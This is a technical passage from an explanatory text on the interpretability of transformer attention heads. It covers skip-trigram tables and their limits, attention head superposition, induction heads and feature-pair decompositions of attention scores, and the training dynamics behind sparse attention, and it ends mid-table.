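Elhage and colleagues describe a one-layer model as an ensemble of a table of token pairs and several skip-trigram models. The two are not mathematically equivalent. A small counterexample has only four possible strings: ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. The model must predict the last letter when it reaches Q.

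Knowing any one earlier letter leaves T and F equally likely. Suppose nevertheless that each letter before Q adds a fixed amount to the logit of T minus the logit of F. Call these amounts $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, and let $q$ be the contribution of Q itself. The strings that end in T require

$$a + c + q > 0, \qquad b + d + q > 0$$

and those that end in F require

$$a + d + q < 0, \qquad b + c + q < 0$$

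Adding the first pair shows that $a+b+c+d+2q$ is positive, but adding the second shows that the same sum is negative. So no set of skip-trigrams can solve the task, even with help from the direct path.

A one-layer model with two heads can predict T at Q when the context contains A and C or B and D, and F when it contains A and D or B and C. From Q, the first head gives B a very high score, C and D a score of zero, and A and Q very low scores. Attending to B has no effect, while attending to C raises T and attending to D raises F. The second head swaps the roles of A and B and the effects of C and D.

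| Text | First head attends to | Second head attends to | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACQ | C, raises T | A, no effect | T |
| ADQ | D, raises F | A, no effect | F |
| BCQ | B, no effect | C, raises F | F |
| BDQ | B, no effect | D, raises T | T |

B has no direct effect on the logits, but it takes weight away from C and D and so switches the first head off. This is possible because the softmax denominator includes the scores of all visible tokens.

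A token's contribution would be fixed only if the rest of the softmax denominator stayed constant. In the earlier example with "Israel", adding one token with a score of 11 would lower the weight on "Israel" from 89% to 12%, even if the added token had an OV effect of zero.

The additive description works best in heads that spread their attention widely. GPT-2's contextual heads average over dozens of tokens, so the softmax denominator is nearly constant and the contributions almost add. In a sparse head, a second strong match can take much of the attention weight from the first. Skip-trigrams are therefore a safer description when a text contains just one strong match.

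Another objection is that the tables can mislead when read without looking at real text. A hypothetical head might promote related nouns in news articles but, in code, attend to Python keywords with no effect on the logits. Its largest entries would be the noun pairs, which would not show that the head is inactive in Python files. The tables alone cannot rule out such a case because they do not show which tokens tend to occur together.

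One of the framework's authors accepted the counterexample and described it as skip-trigrams competing for attention. The author compared them to proteins, where a table of how strongly each protein binds to others is still correct even though a strong binder can block a weaker one. The author had known that skip-trigrams compete but had not realised that competition could produce this behaviour. In the original paper, "independent" meant that the heads act separately, not that each skip-trigram does. According to a footnote in that paper, the softmax makes each weight depend on all the visible tokens.

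The same author agreed that it helps to see a model running on real text. But an explanation based on familiar inputs may fail on unfamiliar ones, where safety matters most. A full table of scores also covers combinations that rarely occur in training.

Despite the objection, the tables still determine the model's output when combined with the softmax and the position terms, if one allows for layer normalisation. But their entries cannot be added up as if each skip-trigram had a fixed effect. How far real models depart from that simple sum is an empirical question. An informal check, reported without figures, found the fit fair but not excellent.

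Elhage and colleagues claim only a limited understanding of one-layer models. They compare it to having the coefficients of a giant linear regression, or a large database they know how to query. The algorithm is no longer mysterious, but nobody can hold all the entries in mind.

### Patterns spread across heads

Even a correct table for one head can mislead if several heads contribute to the same effect. If two heads always had the same attention pattern, only the sum of their OV circuits would matter. One could add an effect to the first circuit and subtract it from the second without changing any prediction, as long as each circuit still fitted into 64 dimensions. Elhage and colleagues note that two heads in a model sometimes do have the same pattern, which lets them move more information than one head can.

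A stronger possibility is attention head superposition, in which a layer represents more attention patterns than it has heads. Each pattern uses a combination of heads, and each head contributes to several unrelated patterns. The idea extends an established account of neurons, in which a layer can represent more features than it has neurons if few features are active at once.

*Circuits Updates — May 2023* tested this in small one-layer models. It is a set of informal notes from Anthropic, the AI company that also published the framework. The models were trained on random tokens in which certain skip-trigrams occurred more often than chance. As in the two "keep" phrases, different current tokens had to attend to the same earlier token but predict different next tokens. When there were more such skip-trigrams than heads, the models spread each one over at least two heads.

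Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) reinterpreted the result after examining a model with two heads. Two heads turned out to be enough for a large number of these skip-trigrams, with no error at all. Applied to the "keep" phrases, the method works like this:

- The first head attends to the current token. It raises "mind" after "in" and "bay" after "at", whether or not "keep" has occurred.
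- The second head attends to "keep" if it is present, with no effect on the logits. Otherwise it attends to the current token and exactly cancels the first head.

The phrases are therefore completed only if "keep" has occurred, and "keep ... in bay" gets no boost. This is the same use of competition as in the four-string example, and here the model learned it in training. In practice, each trained head handled part of the set, and the heads did not divide cleanly into these two roles.

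Reading the tables for skip-trigrams would be badly misleading here, because "keep" has no effect on any logit and so neither head's table contains an entry for "keep ... in mind". Anthropic was no longer sure that the example counted as superposition. A comment on *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* raises the same doubt about a later experiment, suggesting that the researchers may have missed the model's real algorithm because they were thinking in skip-trigrams.

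*Gated Attention Blocks* tries to undo the spreading by training a modified attention block to reproduce the original's outputs, with a penalty that discourages heads from being active together. On small models of this kind, each skip-trigram ended up in a single new head. But matching outputs does not prove that the original worked the same way. If the original used cancellation, a block with a separate head for each phrase would reproduce its behaviour through a different mechanism.

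### A cleaner toy example

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a second toy model that fits the idea of superposition better. It starts with five true heads, each with a sparse attention pattern and a sparse OV circuit. A single learned matrix combines the five patterns into two and the five OV circuits into two. The model must reproduce the output of the original five heads after a step that replaces negative numbers with zero.

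Write $m_i$ for the pair of numbers that says how strongly true head $i$ uses each of the two new heads. Multiplying out the combined heads gives

$$\sum_{i,k} (m_i \cdot m_k)\, A_i\, \text{OV}_k$$

where $A_i$ and $\text{OV}_k$ are the original patterns and circuits. The terms with $i = k$ are the wanted ones. The others are interference, in which the pattern of one head moves information through the circuit of another.

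Two dimensions cannot hold five perpendicular vectors, so some of them must interfere. If the five vectors had length 1 and were evenly spaced around a circle, neighbours would interfere with strength 0.31 and the other pairs with strength −0.81. When the OV circuits are sparse, the wrong circuit usually has little to move, and the final step removes many of the negative errors. Anthropic found that the five heads formed a regular geometry, like features in earlier models of neurons, but this tended not to happen with dense OV circuits.

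The example shows that packing can help, but its task is easier than a real attention layer's. The attention patterns are given as inputs instead of being computed from queries and keys. The learned combinations can also contain negative weights, which a softmax never produces.

### Evidence from trained language models

Trained models give some less direct evidence. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) notes that several heads often appear to do the same job on some kinds of text. But this could be duplication, which alone does not let a layer hold more patterns than it has heads.

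In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tested whether attention heads share functions in an 18-layer model. They trained a substitute for an attention layer. The substitute had 100,000 features, each of which moved one kind of information using its own mixture of the original heads' patterns. They then trained a version in which each feature could use only one head. At the same reconstruction error, that version usually needed two to four times as many active features, and its features more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated.

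This favours superposition, but some of the advantage may come from the extra freedom of mixtures, which can subtract one pattern from another. Many of the features added the current token and subtracted the previous one.

Jermyn and colleagues also looked for a separate family of skip-trigram features. They expected features with similar head mixtures to form many small clusters and a few large ones, because a skip-trigram needs to move only one number while general copying needs to move many. Instead, the cluster sizes followed a smooth curve, with no gap between small and large. In larger models, skip-trigram heads may therefore be one end of a range rather than a distinct type.

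He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, replaced each attention layer's heads with thousands of smaller units that each move a single number along one direction. In this method, called low-rank sparse attention, only the most active units contribute at each token, and training makes their sum match the original layer's output. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, about 6,000 units replaced the 12 heads of each layer, with 64 active per token. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 32,000 units replaced the 32 heads of each layer.

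Many units had a narrow function. One unit in Pythia responded to Apple products and another to the words "public static" in Java code. When Llama was given the text "36+62=", three units attended from the equals sign to the first number. One responded to numbers from 27 to 43, one to final digits from 4 to 6, and one to final digits from 6 to 8. The only number that meets all three conditions is 36. These units resemble skip-trigrams, but with groups of tokens in place of single tokens.

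He and colleagues then counted how many of the original heads in Pythia it took to account for 90% of each unit's output. About half the units needed one head, a quarter needed two, and the rest needed three or more. In their main text, they report that about 25% of units are spread over several heads, which matches only the group that needed three or more. The 90% threshold is strict, since a unit that gets 85% of its output from one head counts as shared.

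A single head can also serve several purposes. He and colleagues cite earlier work on successor heads, which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "1" into "2". The same heads copy tokens and complete acronyms. A table of such a head's largest entries would mix these functions.

The new units are easier to read than the original heads, but they are not fully separate. Groups of 64 units in Pythia share the same queries and keys. Most of the available units never became active. In one comparison, the units left about 11% of the variance in the original output unexplained. An automated system rated the units better than features from an established decomposition method in 6 of 24 comparisons, worse in 3 and about the same in 15.

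Methods that decompose parameters instead of outputs also find components that span multiple heads. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) found no component of the attention matrices that lay entirely within one head. It treats this as only weak evidence of shared computation, because a component's nonzero parameters in a head may not do anything important. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), such decompositions have been scaled only to models with about 100 million parameters.

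Work on bracket matching gives a more general reason not to interpret heads one at a time. *Transformers Are Uninterpretable with Myopic Methods* (Wen, 2023) studied models that recognise correctly nested brackets. In these models, one layer's attention pattern can be nearly random while the network still works, and ordinary training reaches very different solutions to the same task.

Most of these methods are better at explaining what information a head moves than why it attends where it does. Jermyn et al. consider the latter the largest unsolved part of the problem. He et al. found that their units worked much worse when queries and keys had fewer dimensions than in the original heads, so even a unit that moves one number may need a complicated match between queries and keys to find it.

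Query-key matching can also involve superposition. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) describes a toy model in which a head had to match two hidden properties. The head kept the properties apart when its queries and keys had enough dimensions, but otherwise packed both into the same dimensions, so a high score could no longer be traced cleanly to one property. How often this happens in real language models is still unknown.

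## Content matching in models with more than one layer

In a one-layer model, the key for "Israel" is the same in every text, apart from the effect of its position. From the second layer on, keys and queries also depend on the output of earlier heads, so a head can attend to a token because of the words around it.

### What a second layer can match

After the first layer of an attention-only model, the vector of the token at position $i$ is

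$$x_i = t_i + \sum_h \sum_{k \le i} A^h_{ik}\, W_O^h W_V^h\, t_k$$

where $t_i$ is its embedding and $h$ runs over the first layer's heads. A second-layer score multiplies two such sums, one on the query's side and one on the key's. With twelve heads in the first layer, each sum has 13 parts, so the score has 169 terms. One of them is the token-token match of a one-layer model. In the others, an earlier head has contributed to the query (Q-composition), to the key (K-composition) or to both. Earlier heads can also contribute to the values (V-composition), which changes what the head moves but not where it attends.

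Elhage and colleagues measured K-composition between an earlier head, marked $p$, and a later one with the ratio

$$\frac{\|W_Q^T W_K\, W_O^p W_V^p\|}{\|W_Q^T W_K\|\;\|W_O^p W_V^p\|}$$

where the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The ratio is high if the later head's keys depend on the directions to which the earlier head writes. In their two-layer model, only K-composition clearly exceeded the level of random matrices, and it involved only one first-layer head, which attends mainly to the previous token. Most second-layer heads showed no substantial composition and worked roughly like skip-trigram heads. A bug distorted the original diagram of these ratios, which they have since corrected. The evidence from the heads' behaviour does not depend on it.

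### Induction heads, step by step

The second-layer heads that did use the previous-token head are induction heads, which continue a sequence that occurred earlier in the text. Suppose a text contains "red lamp blue door" and the current token is a second "red".

| Token | What the previous-token head adds to its vector |
|---|---|
| red | the token before the phrase |
| lamp | "red" |
| blue | "lamp" |
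| door | "blue" |
| red (current) | the token before it |

The induction head forms its query from the current token, "red", and its keys from the previous-token head's output. The query matches the key of "lamp" because the token before it was "red". The head attends to "lamp", and its OV circuit raises the probability that "lamp" comes next.

If $M$ is the induction head's $W_Q^T W_K/\sqrt{d}$ and the earlier head attends only to the previous token, the relevant part of the score is

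$$t_i^T\, M\, W_O^p W_V^p\, t_{j-1}$$

The query-key product compares the current token with the token before token $j$. It must be large whenever those two tokens are the same, whichever token that is. A head in a one-layer model would need to have learned in training that "lamp" can follow "red".

The induction head attends more sharply when the previous-token head is sharper. Suppose a full match adds 10 to the score and all other scores are zero. If the previous-token head gives all its weight to the previous token, "lamp" gets 96% of the induction head's weight in a text of 1,000 tokens. If the previous-token head instead gives 70% to the previous token and 15% each to the current token and the one two back, the key of "lamp" contains less of "red" and its score falls to 7. "Blue" and both copies of "red" now score 1.5, and the weight on "lamp" drops to 52%.

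Elhage and colleagues tested their explanation on random tokens repeated three times, so knowledge of ordinary word sequences could not help. The induction heads still attended to the tokens that had followed earlier copies of the current one. When a token has no earlier copy, these heads attend to the marker at the start of the text. Their weights are sparse in both cases, but the heads match content only when there is an earlier copy.

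The parameters support this explanation too. For all the induction heads, the eigenvalues of the key-matching product and of the OV circuit were overwhelmingly positive, as expected if tokens match themselves and the head copies the tokens it attends to. The test is partly circular because Elhage and colleagues had picked out these heads by their strong composition, but strong composition does not by itself make the eigenvalues positive.

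Models that add position vectors to their embeddings can also find the continuation through Q-composition. A duplicate-token head could copy the position of the first "red" into the vector of the second, and a later head could then use that position to attend to the token right after the first "red".

### Matching more than one token

If "red" has occurred twice with different successors, matching that one token doesn't determine which successor to predict. *In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a head that matches two tokens. The model has eight layers with one head each, and was trained to continue strings from artificial languages that it had to infer from examples in its input.

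The heads in layers 2 and 3 both attended to the previous token. After layer 2, each token's vector also contained the token before it, so layer 3 could copy the token two back when it copied from the previous token. A head in layer 5 then attended to the tokens that had followed earlier copies of the last two tokens. Because the score is a sum, a head can give more weight to a double match without a separate rule for it. If each matching token adds 5, a double match scores 5 higher than a single one, which makes its weight about 150 times as large.

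The attention patterns alone do not prove that the model uses this head for its predictions, but a second experiment showed that such matching is useful. Akyürek and colleagues built versions of these heads with fixed attention patterns into language models with 340 million parameters. The heads spread their weight evenly over all earlier matches of one, two or three tokens. Perplexity fell from 16.96 to 15.82 in a transformer and from 15.65 to 15.24 in a recurrent model. Heads that matched only one token lowered the recurrent model's perplexity less, to 15.54. The models had trained on only 7 billion tokens, and larger models may learn longer matches without built-in heads.

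### Sorting the heads of a two-layer model

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, classified every head in a two-layer attention-only model with 3 million parameters. They replaced each head's output with its average and collected the 1,000 predictions that worsened most. A program checked whether each prediction continued a repeated sequence, closed a bracket, or completed an n-gram (a common run of tokens) or a skip n-gram (one that allows gaps, like a skip-trigram). They also looked at where the heads attended and inspected many cases by hand.

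| Type | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Previous-token | 2 | 0 |
| Current-token | 1 | 0 |
| Induction | 0 | 2 |
| Multigram | 5 | 6 |

Multigram heads memorise n-grams and skip n-grams. Head 1:4 (layer 1, head 4, both numbered from 0) completes phrases such as "prevent ... from" and "keep ... safe", while head 1:3 handles "neither ... nor" and the full stops in abbreviations.

The category is broad because it includes every head that did not fit another type. The test for an n-gram was also lenient, since a run of tokens from the most attended token to the predicted one had to occur only twice among the collected cases. The label is therefore better evidence of what a head helps predict than of how it does so.

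The model developed in five stages, which Wang and colleagues take from earlier work on the same training run:

1. It learned bigrams, the pairs of tokens that often occur together.
2. It learned n-grams and skip n-grams.
3. Previous-token heads developed.
4. Induction heads developed.
5. The model settled towards its final state.

Previous-token heads formed before the induction heads that depend on them. The order also affected what individual heads did. The table compares some heads at step 8,500, around the end of the third stage of training, with the same heads at step 50,000.

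| Head | Step 8,500 | Step 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0:0 | Spread attention over earlier spaces, helped predict "years ago" | Phrases such as "Chamber of Commerce" |
| 0:1 and 0:4 | Helped predict n-grams | Previous-token heads |
| 0:7 | Completed words such as "transactions" | Helped predict closing brackets |
| 1:0 | No apparent role in "years ago" | Helped predict "years ago" |

The change in heads 0:1 and 0:4 may be smaller than it looks. A head that attends to the previous token can help predict n-grams directly, so it could have the same attention pattern at both steps and only later start to provide input to the induction heads.

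### What the complexity measure means

Wang and colleagues also tracked each head with the refined local learning coefficient, which measures how precisely training has to set the head's parameters. They hold the rest of the model fixed and consider all nearby settings of one head's parameters that raise the loss by less than a small amount $\epsilon$. If these settings fill a volume $V(\epsilon)$, the coefficient is

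$$\lambda = -\log_2 \frac{V(\epsilon/2)}{V(\epsilon)}$$

in the limit of very small $\epsilon$. It gives the number of extra bits needed to specify the parameters when the tolerance is halved. If the loss rises with the square of a single parameter's error, halving the tolerance shrinks the allowed range by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, and the coefficient is one half. A parameter that has no effect on the loss adds nothing. A head that stores many separate facts should therefore have a higher coefficient than one that applies a simple rule.

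The measurements mostly fit this expectation. In the second layer, the induction heads and the bracket-matching head had low values, and heads with higher values had memorised more distinct patterns. The values for heads of the same type also followed similar curves during training. The measure can also be computed on a particular kind of text. The two induction heads had nearly equal values on general text, but head 1:6 had a higher value than 1:7 on code. Removing 1:6 mainly hurt predictions involving punctuation and special characters.

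These numbers are estimates, because nobody can compute the volumes directly for a model of this size. The method makes small random changes to the parameters and averages the rise in loss. It assumes the model is at a local minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training. Wang and colleagues don't know the true values for transformers and trust only the order of the heads. Replacing each head's output with its output on another text gave nearly the same final order. This supports their ranking, but it also means a simpler test gives much of the same information.

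The grouping of the curves is also uncertain, because each layer has only eight heads and the researchers chose the number of groups by eye. The groups mostly reappeared in three more training runs. However, two of the four runs had only one previous-token head and one induction head, and in some runs the complexity of the whole model did not fall during the third stage, although it had in the original run.

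### Matching nested brackets

Head 1:5 closes brackets, quotation marks and similar pairs. Closing these pairs accounted for 98% of the predictions that worsened most without the head. It attends mainly to the opening symbol that the next token will close. On artificial sentences containing parentheses, the loss rose sharply when Wang and colleagues replaced the head's output with its average.

In text without nested brackets, the head could find an open bracket by token identity and position. Nested brackets are harder. In "( [ x ] y", the next closing bracket should be round, but a head that attends to any opening bracket would attend to both "(" and "[". The key of "[" cannot contain the information that "]" later closed it, because the causal mask hides later tokens. First-layer heads could add the nesting depth to each token's vector. The query at "y" would then match the opening bracket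 at its own depth, which is the round one.

Wang and colleagues used path patching to test whether head 1:5 needs the first layer's multigram heads. They ran the model with those heads' outputs replaced by their averages and saved the output of 1:5. They then ran the model normally, except that they inserted this saved output. Any change in the prediction must therefore come through 1:5. With nested brackets, the patch raised the loss once the first-layer heads had begun to change roles. With unnested brackets, it also raised the loss during the fourth stage, but the effect was small by the end of training.

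Two other observations support the idea that the layers cooperate. At the end of training, but not at step 8,500, averaging head 0:7 hurt the same kinds of prediction as averaging head 1:5. K-composition between the multigram heads of the two layers began to rise again in the fourth stage.

The experiment shows that head 1:5 relies on information from the first layer. It altered all five first-layer multigram heads together, so that information could be the nesting depth or something else. It also changed the queries, keys and values of 1:5 at the same time, so it does not show that the information changes where 1:5 attends.

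### Writing a score as pairs of features

In the middle layers of a larger model, a token's key may depend on whether a name belongs to an aunt or whether an answer is correct. A table of token pairs cannot show this. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) analyzes attention using learned features instead of tokens. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that approximates a vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers label each direction based on the texts in which it is active.

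If feature $m$ has direction $f_m$ and strength $a_{i,m}$ at position $i$, the token's vector is

$$x_i = \sum_m a_{i,m} f_m + b + e_i$$

where $b$ is a fixed bias and $e_i$ is the part that the features miss. Leaving out position, the score becomes

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_{m,n} a_{i,m}\, a_{j,n}\, f_m^T W_Q^T W_K f_n + \text{terms with } b \text{ or } e$$

Each term in the sum corresponds to one feature of the query's token and one of the key's. With 50 active features on each side, the sum has 2,500 terms, which the method sorts by size.

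Kamath and colleagues applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. One text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again, where the model predicts "Sally". As in the small model, this takes two steps:

1. At "Sally", a set of heads attends to "Aunt" and adds the information that the previous token was "Aunt". The largest terms pair a "first name" feature in the query with a "title before a name" feature in the key. These heads are thus partly looking for a title, whereas a purely positional head would attend to any previous token.
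2. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to "Sally". Their scores combine a general search for names with a search for names of aunts and uncles.

They then scaled the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" down and into negative values, but only in the selected heads' key computations. The model then predicted common names for aunts instead of "Sally". This is good evidence that these features help direct attention, although the effect required altering 3% to 10% of all heads. Altering fewer than half as many was enough when the other heads' attention patterns were kept fixed, perhaps because later heads otherwise compensate.

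In a version with "Aunt Mary Sue", two matches add up. At the second "Mary", one large term pairs "Mary" with "token after Mary", and another pairs two features for the names of aunts or uncles. The cross terms are weak. If the two matches contributed 4 and 3, "Sue" would score 7, while the first "Mary" would score only 3, because it is also an aunt's name but does not follow "Mary".

Some heads attend when features *don't* match. When the model is asked whether a banana is a certain colour, one set of heads attends from the colour to "banana" if the two match, as with yellow, and a different set does so if they don't, as with red. The pair "yellow" and "banana" raises the attention score in the first set and lowers it in the second. Replacing "yellow" features with a "red" one in the queries of these heads changed the model's answer from yes to no.

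The method explains scores rather than weights. A term may look important even though a competing token has an equally large term, and researchers still have to look for such cases by hand. The missing part $e$ can also hide the explanation. For example, Kamath and colleagues showed that heads attended to tokens with a "correct answer" feature in a multiple-choice question, but they could not fully explain how the model had computed that feature. They also ignored position, which should matter if a text contains several aunts.

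A head's behavior on one text also doesn't establish its general role. Kamath and colleagues expect the same heads to do other things in other texts. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that Anthropic has since built for examining heads across many texts.

### Feature tables and shared directions

Researchers can also calculate feature pairs from parameters alone, like the token tables of a one-layer model. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, did this for models from the Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 families. They passed every feature direction from one layer through the query and key matrices of the next, and applied a softmax to each row of the resulting table. A feature is a "query specialist" if, in at least one head, ten key features receive more than 95% of its simulated attention. A feature is a "key hub" if it receives, on average,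 more than 25% of the simulated attention of the ten query features that attend to it most.

Removing a query specialist from a real text changed the head's attention much more than removing another feature of similar size at the same position. The median ratio between the two changes was 43 to 2,161, depending on the model and layer, and 9 to 37 for key hubs. The test did not measure whether the table predicts which token gains or loses weight. The simulated softmax makes all features compete at once, whereas a real text contains only some of them, in combination. The score formula also omits the rotation that these models use to encode position.

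*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) builds rules resembling skip-trigrams from pairs of features in GPT-2 small. It assumes that the feature that attracts attention also promotes the head's output. This assumption fails for induction heads, which attend to "lamp" because "red" comes before it, but copy "lamp" itself.

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* needs no dictionary of features. It starts from a property that a researcher suspects a head of matching, and collects queries $q$ together with keys that share the property ($k^+$) and keys that do not ($k^-$). The difference between the average products,

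$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q\,(k^+)^T\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q\,(k^-)^T\big]$$

keeps the part of the match that depends on the property, provided everything else stays the same on average. A standard matrix decomposition then gives the directions involved in the queries and in the keys.

The method was applied to heads in Llama 3.1-8B that the model uses to answer questions such as "Which box is the jam in?" after reading a list of objects and their boxes. Part of the match between query and key depended on the object's place in the list and used two or three directions. Another part depended on which object it was and used nine or ten. Swapping both parts between the keys of two boxes moved most of the attention from the right box to the wrong one, while swapping the same number of random directions had almost no effect.

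In heads that pick out all the fruits or all the animals in a list, each category used a single direction. Swapping the category directions moved only part of the attention, so these heads must also match something else. The method can measure how much of a score is unexplained, but a researcher has to guess the missing property before the method can find the directions for it.

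## How sparse patterns form during training

A model starts training with small random parameters, so its attention scores are close to zero and nearly every head spreads its attention almost evenly across tokens. A head becomes sparse only if training makes the scores of a few tokens much higher than the rest.

### The gradient on a score

Training moves each parameter by small steps in the direction that lowers the loss, a measure of prediction error. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, derive what this does to a single score. Let $L$ be the loss and $o_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$ the head's weighted average of values at position $i$. Adding a little more of token $j$'s value to this average lowers the loss at the rate

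$$b_{ij} = -\frac{\partial L}{\partial o_i} \cdot v_j$$

which we can call the token's benefit. But weights must sum to one, so a higher score for token $j$ also takes weight from the other tokens, in proportion to what they have. The net effect is

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_{ij}} = A_{ij}\Big(b_{ij} - \sum_k A_{ik}\, b_{ik}\Big)$$

Gradient descent raises a token's attention score if the token's benefit is above the head's current average benefit, and lowers it if the benefit is below that average. A token whose value helps can therefore still lose weight if the others help more.

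Suppose a head gives four tokens a weight of 0.25 each, and the first has a benefit of 2 while the others have 0. The average benefit is 0.5, so the push on the first token's score is 0.25 × (2 − 0.5) = 0.375, and the push on each of the others is −0.125. If the head spread its weight equally over 1,000 tokens instead, the push on the first token's score would be only about 0.002, nearly 190 times smaller.

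The factor $A_{ij}$ also makes the gradient on a token's attention score very small when the token has almost no weight, however useful the token would be. A head that has already concentrated on one token is therefore slow to shift to a better one.

Values change at the same time. Each moves in the direction that reduces the error of the queries that attend to it, with more influence from queries that give it more weight. This creates a feedback loop, because a token that gets more weight develops a more useful value for those queries, which raises its score further. Agarwal and colleagues derived these equations for a single head and illustrated them with small simulations. In a real model, scores and values cannot move independently, because all tokens share the same query, key and value matrices.

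### Why the first steps are slow

At the start of training, both halves of the feedback loop are weak. The values carry no useful information yet, so attending to one token helps no more than attending to another. Attention is also spread over the whole text, so the useful token contributes little to the output and its value improves slowly.

Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, calculated how long this lasts in a toy model. The model sees $n$ random vectors of length $d$ and must output a fixed linear function of the last one. It has to learn both the function and where to attend. Let $w$ measure how far it has learned the function and $g$ be the score gap in favour of the last vector. Both begin at zero, and early in training they follow approximately

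$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{1+g}{n\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \frac{dg}{dt} = \frac{w}{n\sqrt{d}}$$

The gap $g$ cannot grow until $w$ has grown. At first, $w$ grows in proportion to time and $g$ in proportion to the square of time. After a tenth of the time scale $n\sqrt{d}$, $w$ is 0.1 and $g$ is 0.005. Growth in each then speeds up growth in the other, and the loss drops suddenly after a long plateau.

In simulations of the toy model, the length of the plateau was almost exactly proportional to $n\sqrt{d}$. If the relevant vector appeared $B$ times in the text instead of once, the plateau was about $B$ times shorter, as expected if the head starts out giving that vector $B$ times the weight. Zucchet and colleagues then trained an ordinary two-layer transformer with four heads per layer on a harder version of the task, in which the relevant position varied and a marker identified it. The plateau's length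 scaled as $n^{0.80}$ and $B^{-0.80}$, so four copies of the relevant vector cut it to about a third. The exponents depended on the optimizer and architecture, and plain gradient descent was much slower than Adam, the optimizer used to train most language models.

Repeating content across training examples also shortened the plateau. When one vector often appeared in the relevant position, the model learned the function for that vector early. This taught it where to attend, which then helped with all other vectors. The advantage was temporary, and in more realistic models too much repetition led to overfitting.

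### Content patterns in Scan and Snap

In the toy model, only one position is ever useful, whereas natural text has many candidates. *Scan and Snap* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is an early analysis of which candidates a head comes to favour.

Suppose "K" is followed by "nes" in texts that mention "Israel" and by "remlin" in texts that mention "Russia". Tian and colleagues call "Israel" and "Russia" distinct tokens, because each occurs with only one next token, and "the" a common token, because it occurs with both. The value of "the" can't favour one continuation without harming predictions in the other texts. Attending to "the" therefore helps less than average, and the query "K" shifts weight from "the" to the names.

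They prove a version of this for a model with one attention layer, under several assumptions:

- The model has no position encoding, and texts are so long that each token's share of the text equals its probability.
- The output layer, which turns the attended tokens into a prediction, learns much faster than the attention scores.
- A given next token always follows the same current token, although several next tokens can share one.
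- Scores and output effects are two freely adjustable tables of token pairs, both starting at zero.
- The mixtures of tokens that precede different next tokens overlap only weakly.

Under these conditions, the score of every distinct token rises. If there is only one common token, its score falls, but if there are several, their scores fall only under further conditions.

Distinct tokens also compete with one another, and the more frequent ones win. Let $R$ be the ratio between the total weight on a frequent distinct token, counting all its copies, and the total weight on a rarer one for the same prediction. If training has raised the frequent token's score by $\Delta s$, then

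$$R(t)^2 - 1 = \big(R(0)^2 - 1\big)\, e^{2\Delta s}$$

A token that is twice as frequent as another starts with $R = 2$, because every copy begins with the same weight. Once its score has risen by 1, $R$ is 4.8, and after a rise of 2 it is 12.8. The head thus drops the rarest tokens first, then increasingly frequent ones, which is the "scan" of the title. Two equally frequent tokens keep equal weights if they start with the same score.

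If the scores kept growing at the same pace, the most frequent distinct token would end up with all the weight. Tian and colleagues argue that the growth slows sharply before then, at a time of roughly

$$t_0 \approx \frac{2K \ln M}{\eta}$$

where $K$ is the number of possible next tokens, $M$ is the size of the vocabulary and $\eta$ is the output layer's learning rate. With 10 next tokens, a vocabulary of 1,000 and a learning rate of 1, this is about 140 steps. Before $t_0$, the rise in the winner's score is of order $\ln t$, and afterwards only of order $\ln \ln t$. Extending training from a thousand steps to a million raises $\ln \ln t$ by just 0.7, so the pattern looks frozen although it never quite stops changing.

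The slowdown happens because the error shrinks. Once the output layer predicts well from the current mixture of tokens, $\partial L/\partial o_i$ is small, so every token's benefit is small too. An output layer with a higher learning rate reaches this point sooner and leaves attention less sparse, while raising both learning rates together makes attention sparser. The slowdown is less firmly established than the earlier results because its derivation allows only one common token and one current token, and treats several changing quantities as constant.

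Tian and colleagues first checked the theory on artificial data with 30 tokens, of which 10 were common to two possible next tokens and 10 were distinct to each. With plain gradient descent, attention concentrated on the most frequent distinct tokens, but it was less sparse when the output layer learned ten times faster. With Adam, attention concentrated on different subsets of distinct tokens depending on the learning rate, which the theory doesn't explain.

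They also trained ordinary one-layer and three-layer models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. In both, first-layer attention became sparse and then nearly stopped changing, even though the learning rate was constant. This matches the prediction, but sparse, frozen patterns do not by themselves show that the tokens that kept the attention were the frequent and distinct ones.

### Positional patterns and the division of labour between heads

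The analysis covers only one head, so it cannot explain how several heads come to attend to different tokens. Tian and colleagues suggested that different random starting scores could lead heads to attend to different combinations of tokens. Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, found that in a positional task the heads initially attend to the same tokens.

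Each token in the artificial sequences depends on the 12 before it, in three groups of four. The generator averages the tokens in each group, multiplies each average by a fixed matrix for that group, adds the three results and applies a softmax to get the probabilities for the next token. In the main experiment, the most recent group has the largest matrix, and each earlier group's matrix is smaller by a factor of 1.7. The vocabulary has 50 tokens, and the model is a standard one-layer transformer with three heads and a feed-forward layer.

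| Training step | Where the three heads attend |
|---:|---|
| 0 | Evenly over all visible positions |
| 60 | All three on the most important group, with some weight left on the second |
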